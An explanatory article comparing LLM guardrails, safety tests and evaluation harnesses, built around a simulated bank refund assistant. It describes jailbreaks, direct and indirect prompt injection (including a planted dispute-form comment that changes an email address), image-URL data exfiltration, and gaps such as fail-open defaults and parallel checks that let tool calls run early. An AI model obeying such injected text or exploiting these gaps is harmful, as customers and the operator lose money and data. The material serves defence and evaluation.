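# Runtime guardrails and safety testing tools for LLM applications, compared with general evaluation frameworks

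## What guardrails, safety tests and evaluation frameworks each do

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. Few companies give customers the model alone. They combine it with instructions, documents, connections to their own systems and ordinary code, and the whole product is an LLM application. These applications fail in ways that conventional software does not. The same question can get a correct answer once and a wrong one later, and a persistent customer can sometimes get the model to break a rule that its developers thought was fixed.

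Runtime guardrails check messages and actions while an LLM application is serving people. Safety testing tools attack the application before release and count the failures. Evaluation frameworks run it on prepared cases and score its performance. Some products do more than one of these jobs, but a good result in one is poor evidence about the others.

### The parts of an LLM application

A bank might have a support assistant that customers write to about fees, cards and disputed payments. It looks up the bank's policies and can issue refunds. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek et al., 2026) describes a similar setting, a simulated bank with 698 policy and product documents, where an average task requires about 19 of those documents and nine or ten actions in the bank's systems.

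Suppose a bank customer asks an assistant to refund a $40 card replacement fee. Before the request arrives, the model has received the system prompt, the standing instructions that the bank's developers wrote. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) includes a system prompt for another, simulated bank. It requires the assistant to look up the client's record by email at the start of the conversation, help only one client per conversation, and refuse any request that concerns somebody else. The user message comes next. The application then searches the policy library and copies passages that seem relevant, called retrieved documents, into the model's input. If the policy allows the refund, the model produces a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and specifies the account and amount. The model doesn't move the money itself. Ordinary code reads the call, carries out the refund and returns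 the result to the model as text. The output is the reply the customer reads.

The model receives all of this as one run of text, with the bank's instructions next to the customer's words and paragraphs from documents that someone else may have written. Nothing reliably stops the model from treating a sentence in a document as an instruction. A prompt injection is text that exploits this weakness to make the application follow an attacker's instructions. Tool calls increase the risk because, as *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) points out, a single unsafe call can lose money even when the assistant's final reply sounds cautious.

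### What each kind of tool is for

A guardrail checks a message or action at runtime to determine whether it may go ahead. It sits outside the main model and consists of a detector, which judges whether the text or action breaks a rule, and code that responds to the verdict by blocking the item, changing it or passing it to a person. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) lists several kinds of detector: banned phrases, classifiers trained on harmful content, a second model that judges the main model's output, and monitors that inspect each action of a running program.

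In the refund case, the bank might scan the customer's message for an attempt to override its instructions, and might separately hold any refund above $200 for staff to review. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* explains how such a hold works. The software records the pending action instead of executing it, a person or a policy approves or rejects it, and the same run then resumes. Both checks judge a single message or refund, and a mistake immediately harms the bank if a fraudulent refund goes out or the customer if an honest one is blocked.

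A team uses a safety testing tool to estimate how often an attack works. For example, Pai and Xian built *FraudBench* by adding simulated fraudsters to the simulated bank of Shi and colleagues. In each of its 150 handwritten scenarios, a language model plays a caller with a goal, some stolen or invented knowledge, and a set of pressure tactics, while the assistant under test has 17 tools and the full policy library. Some attacks depend on whether the assistant remembers what the caller said earlier. In one, a caller admits that the money in an account is other people's payroll, then asks for a transfer between two accounts in the same name, which would be routine without the admission. Pai and Xian ran 107 of the scenarios, and four assistants behaved safely in 49% to 65% of them. Each assistant had only one run per scenario, so small differences between them mean little. The failure rate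 also isn't the share of frauds that succeeded, since an assistant can fail by escalating the right case for the wrong reason.

An evaluation framework has the broader purpose of measuring how good the application's answers are on average. The software that runs the evaluation is called an evaluation harness. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies 57 harnesses and describes how they call the model, load the test data, and compute and report the scores. It distinguishes the harness from the benchmark, which consists of the tasks, reference answers and scoring rules. It also notes that the results are usually aggregates on a continuous scale, whereas conventional software tests return a pass or a fail. A fault in the harness can therefore look like a small drop in quality and go unnoticed.

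Shi and colleagues themselves used their bank for this kind of evaluation. Their simulated customers are legitimate, and the assistant succeeds on a task if the bank's database ends in the correct state. The best result in early 2026 came from GPT-5.2, which succeeded on 25.5% of tasks on a single try. No assistant succeeded four times out of four on more than 13.4% of tasks. Newer models have overtaken these, but the gap between the two percentages shows that an average success rate can hide inconsistent results on the same task. Other scoring rules are stricter about the conversation. In its version of a banking support task, *AppSci-Bench* (2026) gives credit only if the assistant reaches the correct outcome and tells the customer every required fact. It separately tracks whether the assistant verified the customer before acting.

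Teams need to test the assistant in the simulated bank with both fraudsters and honest customers, because doing well with one group can mean doing badly with the other. An assistant that refused every refund would stop many fraudsters but be useless to everyone else, while approving every plausible request might satisfy honest customers but let thieves succeed. Public benchmarks don't cover the bank's actual refund policy or customers, so many teams also write a custom harness around their own product, data and rules.

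### Why the model's own training is not enough

Model developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but one reason a bank may need a second check is that those developers have never seen its rules. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "embedded" rails, which are trained into the model, from "programmable" rails, which the application's developer defines outside it. Users cannot easily change embedded rails at runtime, which is a problem if the bank lowers its refund limit and needs the new limit to apply the same day.

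The system prompt is a weak place to put the bank's refund limit. OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, warns in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. In its example, a banking chatbot's system prompt reveals a transaction limit of $5,000 a day, which an attacker can then try to bypass. OWASP says that training a behaviour into a model can be effective, but "it is not a guarantee". It recommends using an independent system to inspect the output and deterministic code to enforce permissions. For the bank, this means that the refund system itself should refuse any amount over the limit, whatever the model outputs.

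There is also evidence that good behaviour in text does not carry over to actions. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) tested four models on written answers and on 400 scenarios with tools. GPT-5.3 produced fewer failing answers than its predecessor, GPT-5.2 (9.4% against 17.0%), but without a guardrail it made unsafe tool calls in more runs (16.8% against 8.0%). Its developers had aimed GPT-5.3 at coding agents, and Verma and colleagues suggest that this made it readier to use tools of any kind. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result shows that a bank should not assume a model will handle refunds safely because its replies are polite.

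In an early test of how much outside checks add, Rebedea and colleagues gave gpt-3.5-turbo equal numbers of harmful and helpful prompts. The model alone blocked 93% of the harmful ones. With checks on both input and output, the share rose to nearly 99%, but 2% of the helpful requests were blocked too. The checks were themselves calls to a language model with separate instructions, so a text that confuses the main model may also confuse its checker. Rebedea and colleagues advise developers to use programmable rails together with embedded ones rather than alone.

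### One detector, two uses

A detector takes in a text and returns a verdict or a score. A team can run the same detector on live traffic as part of a guardrail, or on stored conversations as an offline scorer.

Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores how toxic a comment is, has been used both as a guardrail and for evaluation. Publishers and platforms used it on online conversations, while *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 61 research papers that used it in LLM evaluation, chiefly to label model outputs. Verma and colleagues used their own tool first to score 4,276 stored answers and then to check tool calls before they ran, which reduced the share of runs with an unsafe action from 10.6% to 7.7%. The tool wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless cases.

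An offline scorer can be slow and expensive, so teams often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria. A live detector has to be fast because a customer is waiting, and someone has to choose the score at which it blocks.

If the bank grades its safety tests with the same detector that already guards the application, every attack the detector misses will count as a pass. A milder form of this problem appears in Verma and colleagues' results. After a safety-tuned model rewrote the failing answers under the guidance of their evaluator, 96.9% of them passed that same evaluator. But the average score from a separate judge, which rated only usefulness, dropped from 4.70 to 3.65 on a five-point scale.

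### Counting the errors

Detectors make two kinds of error, which the standard measures treat separately. A false positive is a harmless item that the detector flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. A true positive is a harmful item that it flags.

The table applies the rates that Rebedea and colleagues reported, rounded to 99% and 2%, to an imaginary day when the bank receives 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful.

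| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 99 (true positives) | 1 (false negative) | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 198 (false positives) | 9,702 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 297 | 9,703 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the detector flags, here 99 out of 100. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 99 out of 297, or one in three, so two thirds of the items this guardrail blocks are harmless.

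The detector's precision is lower than in the laboratory only because the mix of traffic has changed. On a test set with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless messages, the same two rates would give 4,950 true positives and 100 false positives, for a precision of 98%. Since most customers of most companies are honest, a buyer can learn very little about live use from precision on a balanced test set. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even less useful. It is 98% in the table, while a detector that never flagged anything would score 99%.

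Safety testers mostly report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve their stated goal. Unlike recall, which measures only the detector, it measures the whole application. A fraudulent refund goes out only if the detector misses the request, the model complies, and the bank's own systems permit the payment, so the attack success rate can be far lower than the detector's miss rate. It also depends heavily on who chose the attacks and what they counted as success. Amer and colleagues conclude that people who write requirements about meaning or effect should state a tolerated error rate, along with the assumed pattern of use and kind of adversary.

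### From content moderation to agents

The first detectors came from online content moderation. Perspective scored comments for publishers, and *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described OpenAI's classifier for categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. In 2023, two releases adapted the idea to conversations with models: NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails in October and Meta's Llama Guard in December. NeMo Guardrails let developers script how a dialogue was allowed to proceed and attach checks to it. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) described the existing moderation services as inadequate because they did not distinguish what a user asks from what a model answers, enforced one fixed policy, and could not be retrained by customers. Llama Guard was a language model that read the policy as part of its input,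 so developers could change the rules by editing the text.

Attention then moved to agents, which are applications that carry out tasks over several steps by calling tools. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), also from Meta, argued that guardrails for chatbots did not fully address the risks of software that edits code or acts on untrusted web pages and emails. By November 2026 the field was crowded, and *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) listed guardrails as one group among several, alongside gateways that inspect the traffic between an agent and its tools, policy engines that apply rules to individual actions, and monitors that watch from the operating system. Guidance has also shifted toward agents. In September 2026 OWASP (2026) issued a separate control standard for them, along with a new edition of its ten main risks for LLM applications. Prompt injection kept first place on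 that list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Perspective's last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which cites lower demand for a standalone tool.

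## The failures these tools look for

Most guardrail and safety testing products look for roughly the same failures: jailbreaks, prompt injection, harmful output, leaks, unsafe tool calls, and answers that are unsupported or off topic. These failures have different causes, and the evidence for them appears in different places, so checking only the user's message will miss several of them.

The ways an application can fail depend on what it can do. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts applications by what they can do beyond producing text. The simplest only reply, others also look up information, and the most flexible can edit files, send emails or run commands. A bank assistant that only replies can insult a customer or give bad advice. If it can search customer records, it can also leak them, and if it can issue refunds, it can lose the bank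 money.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to produce content that its developers want it to refuse. The evidence is in the conversation, which contains a request, often disguised, and a reply with the forbidden content. If the model refuses, there has been an attempt but no violation, although a guardrail may still block the message. For example, a customer might ask the bank's assistant for a film scene in which a retired thief explains, with working details, how to open accounts in other people's names. The bank probably never wrote a rule against this, but the model's developer did, and the reply breaks that rule even if nobody acts on it.

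Prompt injection, by contrast, puts an attacker's instructions in place of the developer's or user's. In an early demonstration, the developer's prompt instructed the model to translate the text that followed from English to French. That text contained an instruction to ignore the directions and output "You have been hacked!" instead, and the model did so. The failure was that the model followed instructions in text it was supposed to translate, even though no content policy forbids the sentence it produced.

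In an LLM application, the developer sets the rules and the user makes requests within them, even if nobody has written this down. Documents and tool results supply information but have no authority. A prompt injection gets the model to treat text as having more authority than it should, and that text may contain no harmful words.

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a form could run as a command. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo, quoted by the software security company ReversingLabs, points out that language models have no equivalent separation, so each defence lowers the chance of an injection "without reaching zero".

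In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a bank customer could write that a supervisor has raised the account's refund limit to $900 and politely ask for the full amount. The violation occurs if the assistant accepts the customer's word as permission to exceed the actual limit.

In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the text somewhere the application will read it, without talking to the assistant. Suppose a fraudster opens a dispute through the bank's web form and writes in the comments field that the account holder has passed all identity checks and needs a new contact email on file. Days later, a member of staff asks the assistant to summarise the open disputes. The assistant treats the comment as an instruction and changes the email address, using permissions that the staff member has and the fraudster does not. The staff member's request was innocent and the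 reply may be a good summary, so the evidence of the attack is in the comments field and the tool call.

This example follows one in OWASP's 2026 list of risks. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from an NTT Data company in Japan, quotes the passage, which names issue trackers, feedback forms and support tickets as places where an outsider can plant text that the application trusts. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a company that sells application security testing, notes that attackers can also hide instructions in images, audio or video, and that an instruction saved in an assistant's memory affects every later conversation that uses that memory.

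Kim and colleagues also describe an attack that involves no instruction. The attacker supplies a false value, such as the account number on a forged invoice, and the application copies it into a payment. A detector that searches documents for commands would not flag the invoice.

In common use, the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" overlap. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP defines prompt injection as any input, from an attacker or a legitimate user, that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. This covers most jailbreaks. Simon Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, keeps the two apart. A single attack can also be both, for example when hidden text in a document makes the assistant abuse the customer. A buyer who sees a detection rate for "prompt injection"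 needs to ask which attacks the vendor counted, because a detector that recognises disguised requests for forbidden content may miss a politely worded instruction in a dispute form.

### Harmful output

Harmful output includes abuse, hatred and threats, which the industry usually calls toxicity, as well as encouragement of self-harm, dangerous instructions and reckless advice. A jailbreak or a planted document can trigger it, but sometimes the model produces it without an attack, such as when it answers a rude customer rudely. The evidence is mainly in the model's reply, but many policies also cover the customer's messages. A bank, for example, would want a person to see a threat against its branch staff.

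The violation is harder to define because the same words can be acceptable or not, depending on the context. A bank customer might paste in a vile message from a scammer and ask whether it is genuine. The bank wants its assistant to help, but a detector that reacts to the words alone would block the request. The assistant may also need to repeat part of the message to explain it.

Advice raises the same difficulty, even without offensive language. Suppose a customer tells the bank's assistant that money is short and asks whether it is safe to skip a few doses of a prescribed medicine until payday. A confident answer about the dose would be a serious failure there, but a hospital might have built its own assistant to discuss exactly that under a doctor's supervision. Similarly, it may be fine for the bank's assistant to explain index funds in general but not to recommend buying one. Someone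 at the bank has to write down what advice is allowed before any tool can check for violations.

### Leaks of personal data, secrets and hidden instructions

OWASP defines sensitive information disclosure as the exposure of confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data through an unauthorised channel, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This often happens without an attacker, as when users accidentally enter personal details or passwords and the application later reveals them to someone else. In other cases, a document search returns another customer's file, or an attacker uses an injection to extract data.

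Whether disclosing data is a violation depends on who receives it. A bank's assistant can give a customer their own account number, but giving the same number to the customer's former spouse is a data breach. A detector that recognises account numbers will flag both replies unless it also checks who is asking.

Kim and colleagues warn that personal data can escape through tool outputs and logs as well as the reply. An injected instruction can also make the model include an image in its reply and put the customer's data in the image's web address. When the chat window loads the image, it sends the data to the attacker's server, and the customer sees at most a small picture. Invicti reports that the 2026 list explicitly covers chat windows that fetch such content automatically. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's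 emails and documents. A crafted email could make it give away sensitive information without anyone clicking anything. Microsoft had already patched the flaw in May and knew of no customer that had suffered a breach.

Leaks of hidden instructions vary in seriousness. OWASP used to list "system prompt leakage" and now lists "hidden context exposure", which, according to SC Media, also covers developer instructions, policy information and the tool descriptions given to the model. Nobody is harmed if customers learn that a bank has told its assistant to be friendly, but a leaked transaction limit, as in OWASP's banking example, is more serious. According to Invicti, the OWASP document treats this exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse, with a severity that ranges from informational to critical. A test that counts every leaked sentence as an equal failure will therefore overstate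 the harmless cases.

### Unsafe tool calls

An unsafe tool call is an action the application should not have taken, or should not have taken yet. A fraudulent customer, a planted document, or the model's misreading of an honest request can cause one. Kim and colleagues add that attackers may write instructions into tool names and descriptions, which the model reads when choosing a tool.

Whether an assistant's function call is safe depends on the function, the account and the amount, and on what happened before the call. For example, a $40 refund to the right account is correct if the assistant has already verified the customer and unsafe if it hasn't, even though the call is identical in both cases.

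OWASP uses the related term excessive agency for a design flaw that allows an unsafe tool call to do damage. Infosecurity Magazine gives its main causes as too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*, describes it in terms of the tools and credentials that developers give the model. If the bank connects its assistant to a general customer database when it needs only a refund function, the excessive agency exists from the first day, even if nothing goes wrong for months. Runtime guardrails and safety tests look for the unsafe calls. Finding excessive agency requires a separate review of the design, and the remedy is to limit the permissions.

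Some calls are harmful only in large numbers. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, also quoted by ReversingLabs, notes that one request can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, especially when an agent keeps retrying a step that fails. Each operation would pass any check of its content, but together they exhaust a budget or slow the service for everyone else.

### Failures with a checkable answer

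Ground truth is the correct verdict against which a team can compare a detector's verdict. For some failures, the team can establish it from facts. The last digit of a payment card number follows from the others by simple arithmetic, so ordinary code can reject most strings of digits that only look like card numbers, although about one random string in ten will pass. Leaks of a known secret are even easier to check. The bank can put a unique made-up password into the system prompt, try to extract it, and search the replies for it. The search will miss the password if the model translates it or spells it backwards, but a person who reads the reply can still say for certain whether it leaked.

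The ground truth for toxicity or medical advice is the judgement of people applying a written policy. Two careful reviewers can disagree about a sarcastic reply without either making a factual mistake. If the policy changes, some of the old labels become wrong. A score in such a category measures agreement with one group's reading of one policy, and it may not apply to a company with different rules.

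Several failures fall between these cases. Code can check whether a refund exceeded the limit, but the caller's right to it may depend on something said ten messages earlier. Prompt injection is easier to verify in a test than in live use. A tester who plants an instruction to change an email address can check the database afterwards to see whether the address changed. In live use, nobody knows in advance what the attacker wants, and an unusual instruction in a document may be legitimate.

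### Unsupported and off-topic answers

An unsupported answer contains a claim that the application's sources do not back up. Suppose the bank's policy allows one free replacement card a year, but the assistant tells a customer that it allows two. The reply is polite, contains no private data, and did not result from an attack. A tool can look for the error by comparing the reply with the retrieved documents.

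An unsupported answer isn't necessarily false, since the assistant may give the correct fee from its training data when the retrieved passages don't mention it. If the policy library contains last year's fee, an answer that repeats it is supported but wrong. Checking answers against the retrieved documents won't catch the outdated fee or a failure to retrieve the right page, so the bank still has to keep its library current.

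An off-topic answer is one outside the application's purpose, such as help with a school essay from a bank assistant. The bank objects even if the essay is excellent, because it pays for the computing time and anything the assistant writes appears under its name. The boundary is again a matter of policy, and a strict one can block legitimate requests, such as a question about exchange rates from a customer who also mentions the weather at their holiday destination.

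Quality evaluation has long covered off-topic answers and answers unsupported by the source text, and guardrail products check for them too. NeMo Guardrails, for example, lets developers restrict a dialogue to approved subjects and check answers against source text. An evaluator usually has a reference answer and can average results over hundreds of questions, while a live guardrail must judge each reply on its own without one.

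OWASP treats unsupported answers as a security matter. Its entry on misinformation covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that looks credible enough to influence a person, an automated workflow or an agent. Invicti illustrates the last case with a coding assistant that invents a vulnerability and files a critical ticket, and an engineer loses three hours as a result. At the bank, a quality problem such as getting the fee policy wrong could lead to an unsafe tool call if the assistant then issues the refund.

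### The OWASP list for 2026

OWASP (2026) posted the new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in early August 2026. Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. For this one, ReversingLabs reports, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Classifiers sorted 6,639 of the records, and the rest, about one in seven, had too little detail to sort.

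The practitioners' vote made up three quarters of each ranking and the incident data one quarter. The project leaders gave the vote more weight so that a single noisy year of data could not override it. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry when the vote and the data differed widely.

| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
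| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data reaches someone with no right to it |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The application has more tools, permissions or autonomy than its job requires |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A third-party model, dataset or software component is unsafe |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone corrupts the data that shapes a model |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Requests use up money or computing capacity without limit |
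| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | A wrong or unsupported answer looks credible enough to act on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage | Users extract instructions or tool descriptions that developers meant to hide |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in document search distort the results or reveal other customers' data |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

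Both the vote and the incidents supported excessive agency's rise from sixth place to third. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces when the list began, whereas agents with memory, tools and permissions are now the norm. The NTT Data column notes that little was added to the entry's text, and concludes that a problem people had long expected is now occurring in practice. Unbounded consumption rose four places. Improper output handling fell five places although its scope grew, so a lower rank doesn't mean that a risk has shrunk.

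The vote and the data disagreed most about the first and seventh entries. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would not have made the list. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight it hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may well be right, but the incident count cannot confirm it, because the count would also be low if successful attacks were rare or if the databases filed them under their consequences. The dispute-form fraud, for instance, begins with an injection, depends on excessive agency and could end in a data leak. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a blog post on the new edition, describes a diagram in the OWASP document that arranges the entries as points of entry, amplifiers and final impacts. Because the categories overlap so much, the counts depend heavily on how the classifiers handled incidents that fit more than one.

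Misinformation showed the opposite pattern. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record. Invicti calls this the widest gap in the list. Some of the gap may come from the sources, since a database of AI harms will contain many wrong answers. Even so, the gap is a warning for a bank that spends its whole safety budget on stopping attackers.

The ranking is a guide to priorities across the industry and doesn't give probabilities for any one product. It also doesn't cover everything guardrails check. For example, toxic replies and off-topic answers have no entries of their own. OWASP has kept a separate top ten for agents since December 2025. Invicti explains that the first list is for models used as a component inside an application, while the agent list is for models that act, with tools and a memory. The bank's assistant falls under both lists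 because it answers questions and issues refunds.

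## Where guardrails act on a request

A request goes through several stages in an LLM application, and a guardrail can inspect it at each one. NeMo Guardrails, for example, has a type of check, called a rail, for every stage. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, input rails apply to the user's message, dialog rails to the course of the conversation, retrieval rails to documents, execution rails to tool calls and their results, and output rails to the reply. Developers choose which rails to switch on. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes input and output rails as the most common, so many applications probably check only the user's message and the reply.

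### One refund, from message to reply

Suppose a customer writes to the bank's assistant: "I'm Dana Reyes. You charged me $40 for a new card, but the first replacement each year is free. Can I have the fee back?"

Input rails run first. They can reject the message, which ends the process, or alter it, for example by masking personal data. The text at this stage is only the customer's own words, so a detector can judge what the customer is attempting without mistaking text from a document for the customer's. The detector can't verify that the writer is Dana Reyes or that the bank owes her the money.

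Dialog rails come next. The library converts the message into a "canonical form", a short standard description of what the user wants, such as "ask for fee refund". It finds the developers' most similar example messages and asks a language model to produce the form. If the developers have scripted a flow for that form, the script determines the next step. Otherwise the model generates the next step from similar scripts. The library then sends a prewritten reply if there is one, or has the model write one.

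With dialog rails, the bank could script a flow that makes the assistant always verify the customer before considering a refund. Dialog rails can act on the order of events, while the other rails mostly check one item at a time. But the model has to classify the message first, and if it files Dana's message under complaints, the refund script won't start.

The assistant now searches the policy library. Retrieval rails check each passage before it enters the model's input, and can drop or alter it. If one passage out of five contains a planted instruction, the rail can remove that passage and keep the other four. A check on the final reply could only reject or edit it, and would have no record of which passage contained the instruction.

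Once the model produces a tool call for the refund, a check can read the exact function, account and amount. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* documents an experimental set of checks for this stage. The call must name a tool the developers declared, and its arguments must fit the tool's schema, a formal description of what the tool accepts. If the bank's schema caps refunds at $200, a call for $900 fails, but a $40 refund to a stranger's account passes because the schema has no information about who is asking.

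The refund system then returns a result, which the model reads. NVIDIA's check confirms that each result belongs to an earlier call and has the right form, but it doesn't examine the content for safety. It would miss an instruction hidden in a customer record. The guardrail library described in OpenAI's *Quickstart* runs its prompt injection check before and after every tool call, to test whether the action matches the user's request.

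Output rails check the reply before Dana reads it. They are the only rails that can judge the final wording, including any false promise or another customer's details. But they run after the money has moved, so blocking the message that confirms the refund doesn't reverse it, and Dana may well ask for the refund again.

### What happens after a verdict

The software company Red Hat lists five things a guardrail can do: block, redact, rewrite, route the request elsewhere, or require confirmation. A guardrail can also record its verdict without taking any other action.

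Blocking is simple, but it can stop harmless messages. The sample configuration in Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* blocks any message that contains a person's name, an email address or the word "password". In the demonstration, it blocks "My name is John Smith". At the bank, it would block Dana's message because she gives her name, and it would block any customer who writes that they forgot their password.

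Redaction would replace Dana's name with a placeholder and let the request continue. The bank's own code can keep the original name and use it to look up the account, so the model never needs it. Rewriting rephrases the text, which may lose an important detail, such as her point that the first replacement is free.

For larger refunds, the bank can ask a person to approve the payment. Under the approval process in the OpenAI guide described earlier, staff don't have to respond immediately, because the application can store the paused run and resume it when a decision arrives. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI also advises giving the reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge it. The same advice suits refunds, because a reviewer who has to read forty messages to find the amount may start approving requests without reading them.

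Logging without blocking lets a team measure how often a new check would have stopped honest customers. Microsoft calls this action "annotate" in Foundry, its cloud service for building AI applications. Foundry offers it for models but not for agents, where a control that detects a risk always blocks. Logs also create a privacy problem, and Red Hat recommends not capturing message content in production.

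By default, OpenAI's library responds to a violation with a tripwire. OpenAI's *Tripwires* explains that the violation raises an exception, an error that halts the run. The developer's code has to catch the exception and determine what the customer sees. A developer can also suppress the tripwire. The run then continues and the verdict appears among the results, but it has no effect unless the application's code reads it.

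By default, tool checks in the same library reject only the one call or result and let the assistant continue and explain the problem, but a setting makes them halt the run. Rejection suits a refund over the limit, since the assistant can tell the customer what the limit is. Halting is safer when a planted document prompted the call, because the document is still in the model's input and the next attempt may use a different tool.

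A blocked message can still reach the model on the next turn, because chat applications usually resend the whole conversation every turn. This happens if the code adds a user's message to the history before the guardrail checks it. OpenAI therefore tells developers to add messages to the history only after they pass the check.

### Blocking and parallel checks

A blocking check finishes before the main model starts, while a parallel check runs at the same time as the model. If the check takes *c* seconds and the model takes *m*, the customer waits *c + m* seconds with a blocking check and the longer of *c* and *m* with a parallel one. Running the check in parallel therefore saves the shorter of the two times.

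Suppose an input check takes 0.3 seconds, the model takes 2 seconds, and an output check takes another 0.3 seconds. The customer waits 2.6 seconds if the model starts after the input check finishes, and 2.3 seconds if the two run in parallel. The output check can't overlap with the model unless it processes the reply in pieces.

Running the check and the model at the same time wastes work on requests that the check then rejects. NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation* uses the example of an application where 2% of requests are unsafe. Out of 10,000 messages, the model would start answering 200 unsafe ones, plus every safe one that the check rejects by mistake. If the check rejects a request before the model finishes, the software cancels the model call and saves some of that work. If the model finishes first, the software holds the answer until the check is done.

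Discarding generated text after a failed input check is tolerable waste, but a tool call may be impossible to undo. Suppose the model and the input check start together, the model produces a refund call after 0.8 seconds, and the check takes 1.2 seconds. If the application executes the call immediately, it issues the refund 0.4 seconds before the check finishes. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent-building software, warns that in the default parallel mode the model may already have run tools when the guardrail triggers.

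The application can avoid this by holding the tool call until the input check finishes. The refund then runs at 1.2 seconds, compared with 2.0 seconds under a blocking check. NVIDIA's speculative mode works this way because the engine returns nothing until it has the input verdict, and it leaves the application to run the tools. If a framework can't hold calls, the bank should use a blocking check for any assistant that moves money.

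Redaction also has to block the model call until it finishes, because a parallel check might find Dana's card number after the model has already received it. OpenAI's library does its masking in a separate "preflight" stage that finishes before the model call. Running several checks in parallel saves time, since three independent checks of 0.3 seconds take 0.9 seconds in sequence and 0.3 together. But NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* cautions that checks which alter the input can produce wrong results when run this way, because the outcome depends on which one finishes first.

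Delays add up when an agent takes several steps. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* describes an add-on that runs input rails before every model call and output rails after every response. If Dana's refund takes three model calls, the add-on runs six checks, which take 1.8 seconds in total at 0.3 seconds each.

### Streaming

Most chat products stream replies, displaying the text while the model is still producing it. A guardrail then has to check unfinished text, and the customer may read a sentence before the guardrail has checked it.

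When NeMo Guardrails streams a reply, by default it collects 200 tokens (a token is a short word or part of a longer one), sends them to the user, and then runs the output rails on them, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming*. If a rail finds a violation, the stream stops with an error, but the user already has the text. Developers can run the check first instead, which delays each chunk by the time the check takes. Smaller chunks get the first words on screen sooner but require more checks. A 600-token reply needs three checks at the default size and twelve with 50-token chunks.

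Each check also covers the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so it can detect a violation that crosses the boundary, such as an account number that starts near the end of one chunk and finishes in the next. By then the customer already has the first few digits, even with the check-first setting, because the first chunk looked harmless on its own.

Products differ in their defaults. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains that Amazon's service scans each chunk before sending it unless the developer chooses asynchronous mode, which sends text immediately and doesn't support masking sensitive information. According to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, the company's library waits for all checks by default, but violating text may briefly appear if the developer turns on streaming. The gateway company Portkey only reports its verdicts on streamed output, so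 the customer's chat window has to act on them.

For the bank, the right setting depends on what a reply could contain. A slightly rude sentence does little damage if it is removed after a second, but removing another customer's address doesn't undo the disclosure. The bank could stream general answers about fees and hold any reply written after the assistant has opened a customer record.

NVIDIA's experimental engine streams the text while gathering the pieces of any tool call in the background. When the stream ends, it validates the call and blocks it if it fails. But Dana could read "I'm refunding your $40 now" a moment before the guardrail blocks the refund, so the application needs a way to correct the statement.

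### Failing open or closed

Sometimes a check returns no verdict because it times out or the service behind it is down. The request then continues if the guardrail fails open, or is stopped if it fails closed.

OpenAI's library fails open by default, a setting its documentation calls "fail-safe". If a check can't run, the library reports that the tripwire did not trigger, just as it does for a clean result. If a developer enters an invalid model name for the detector, every message therefore passes. The "fail-secure" setting raises an error instead.

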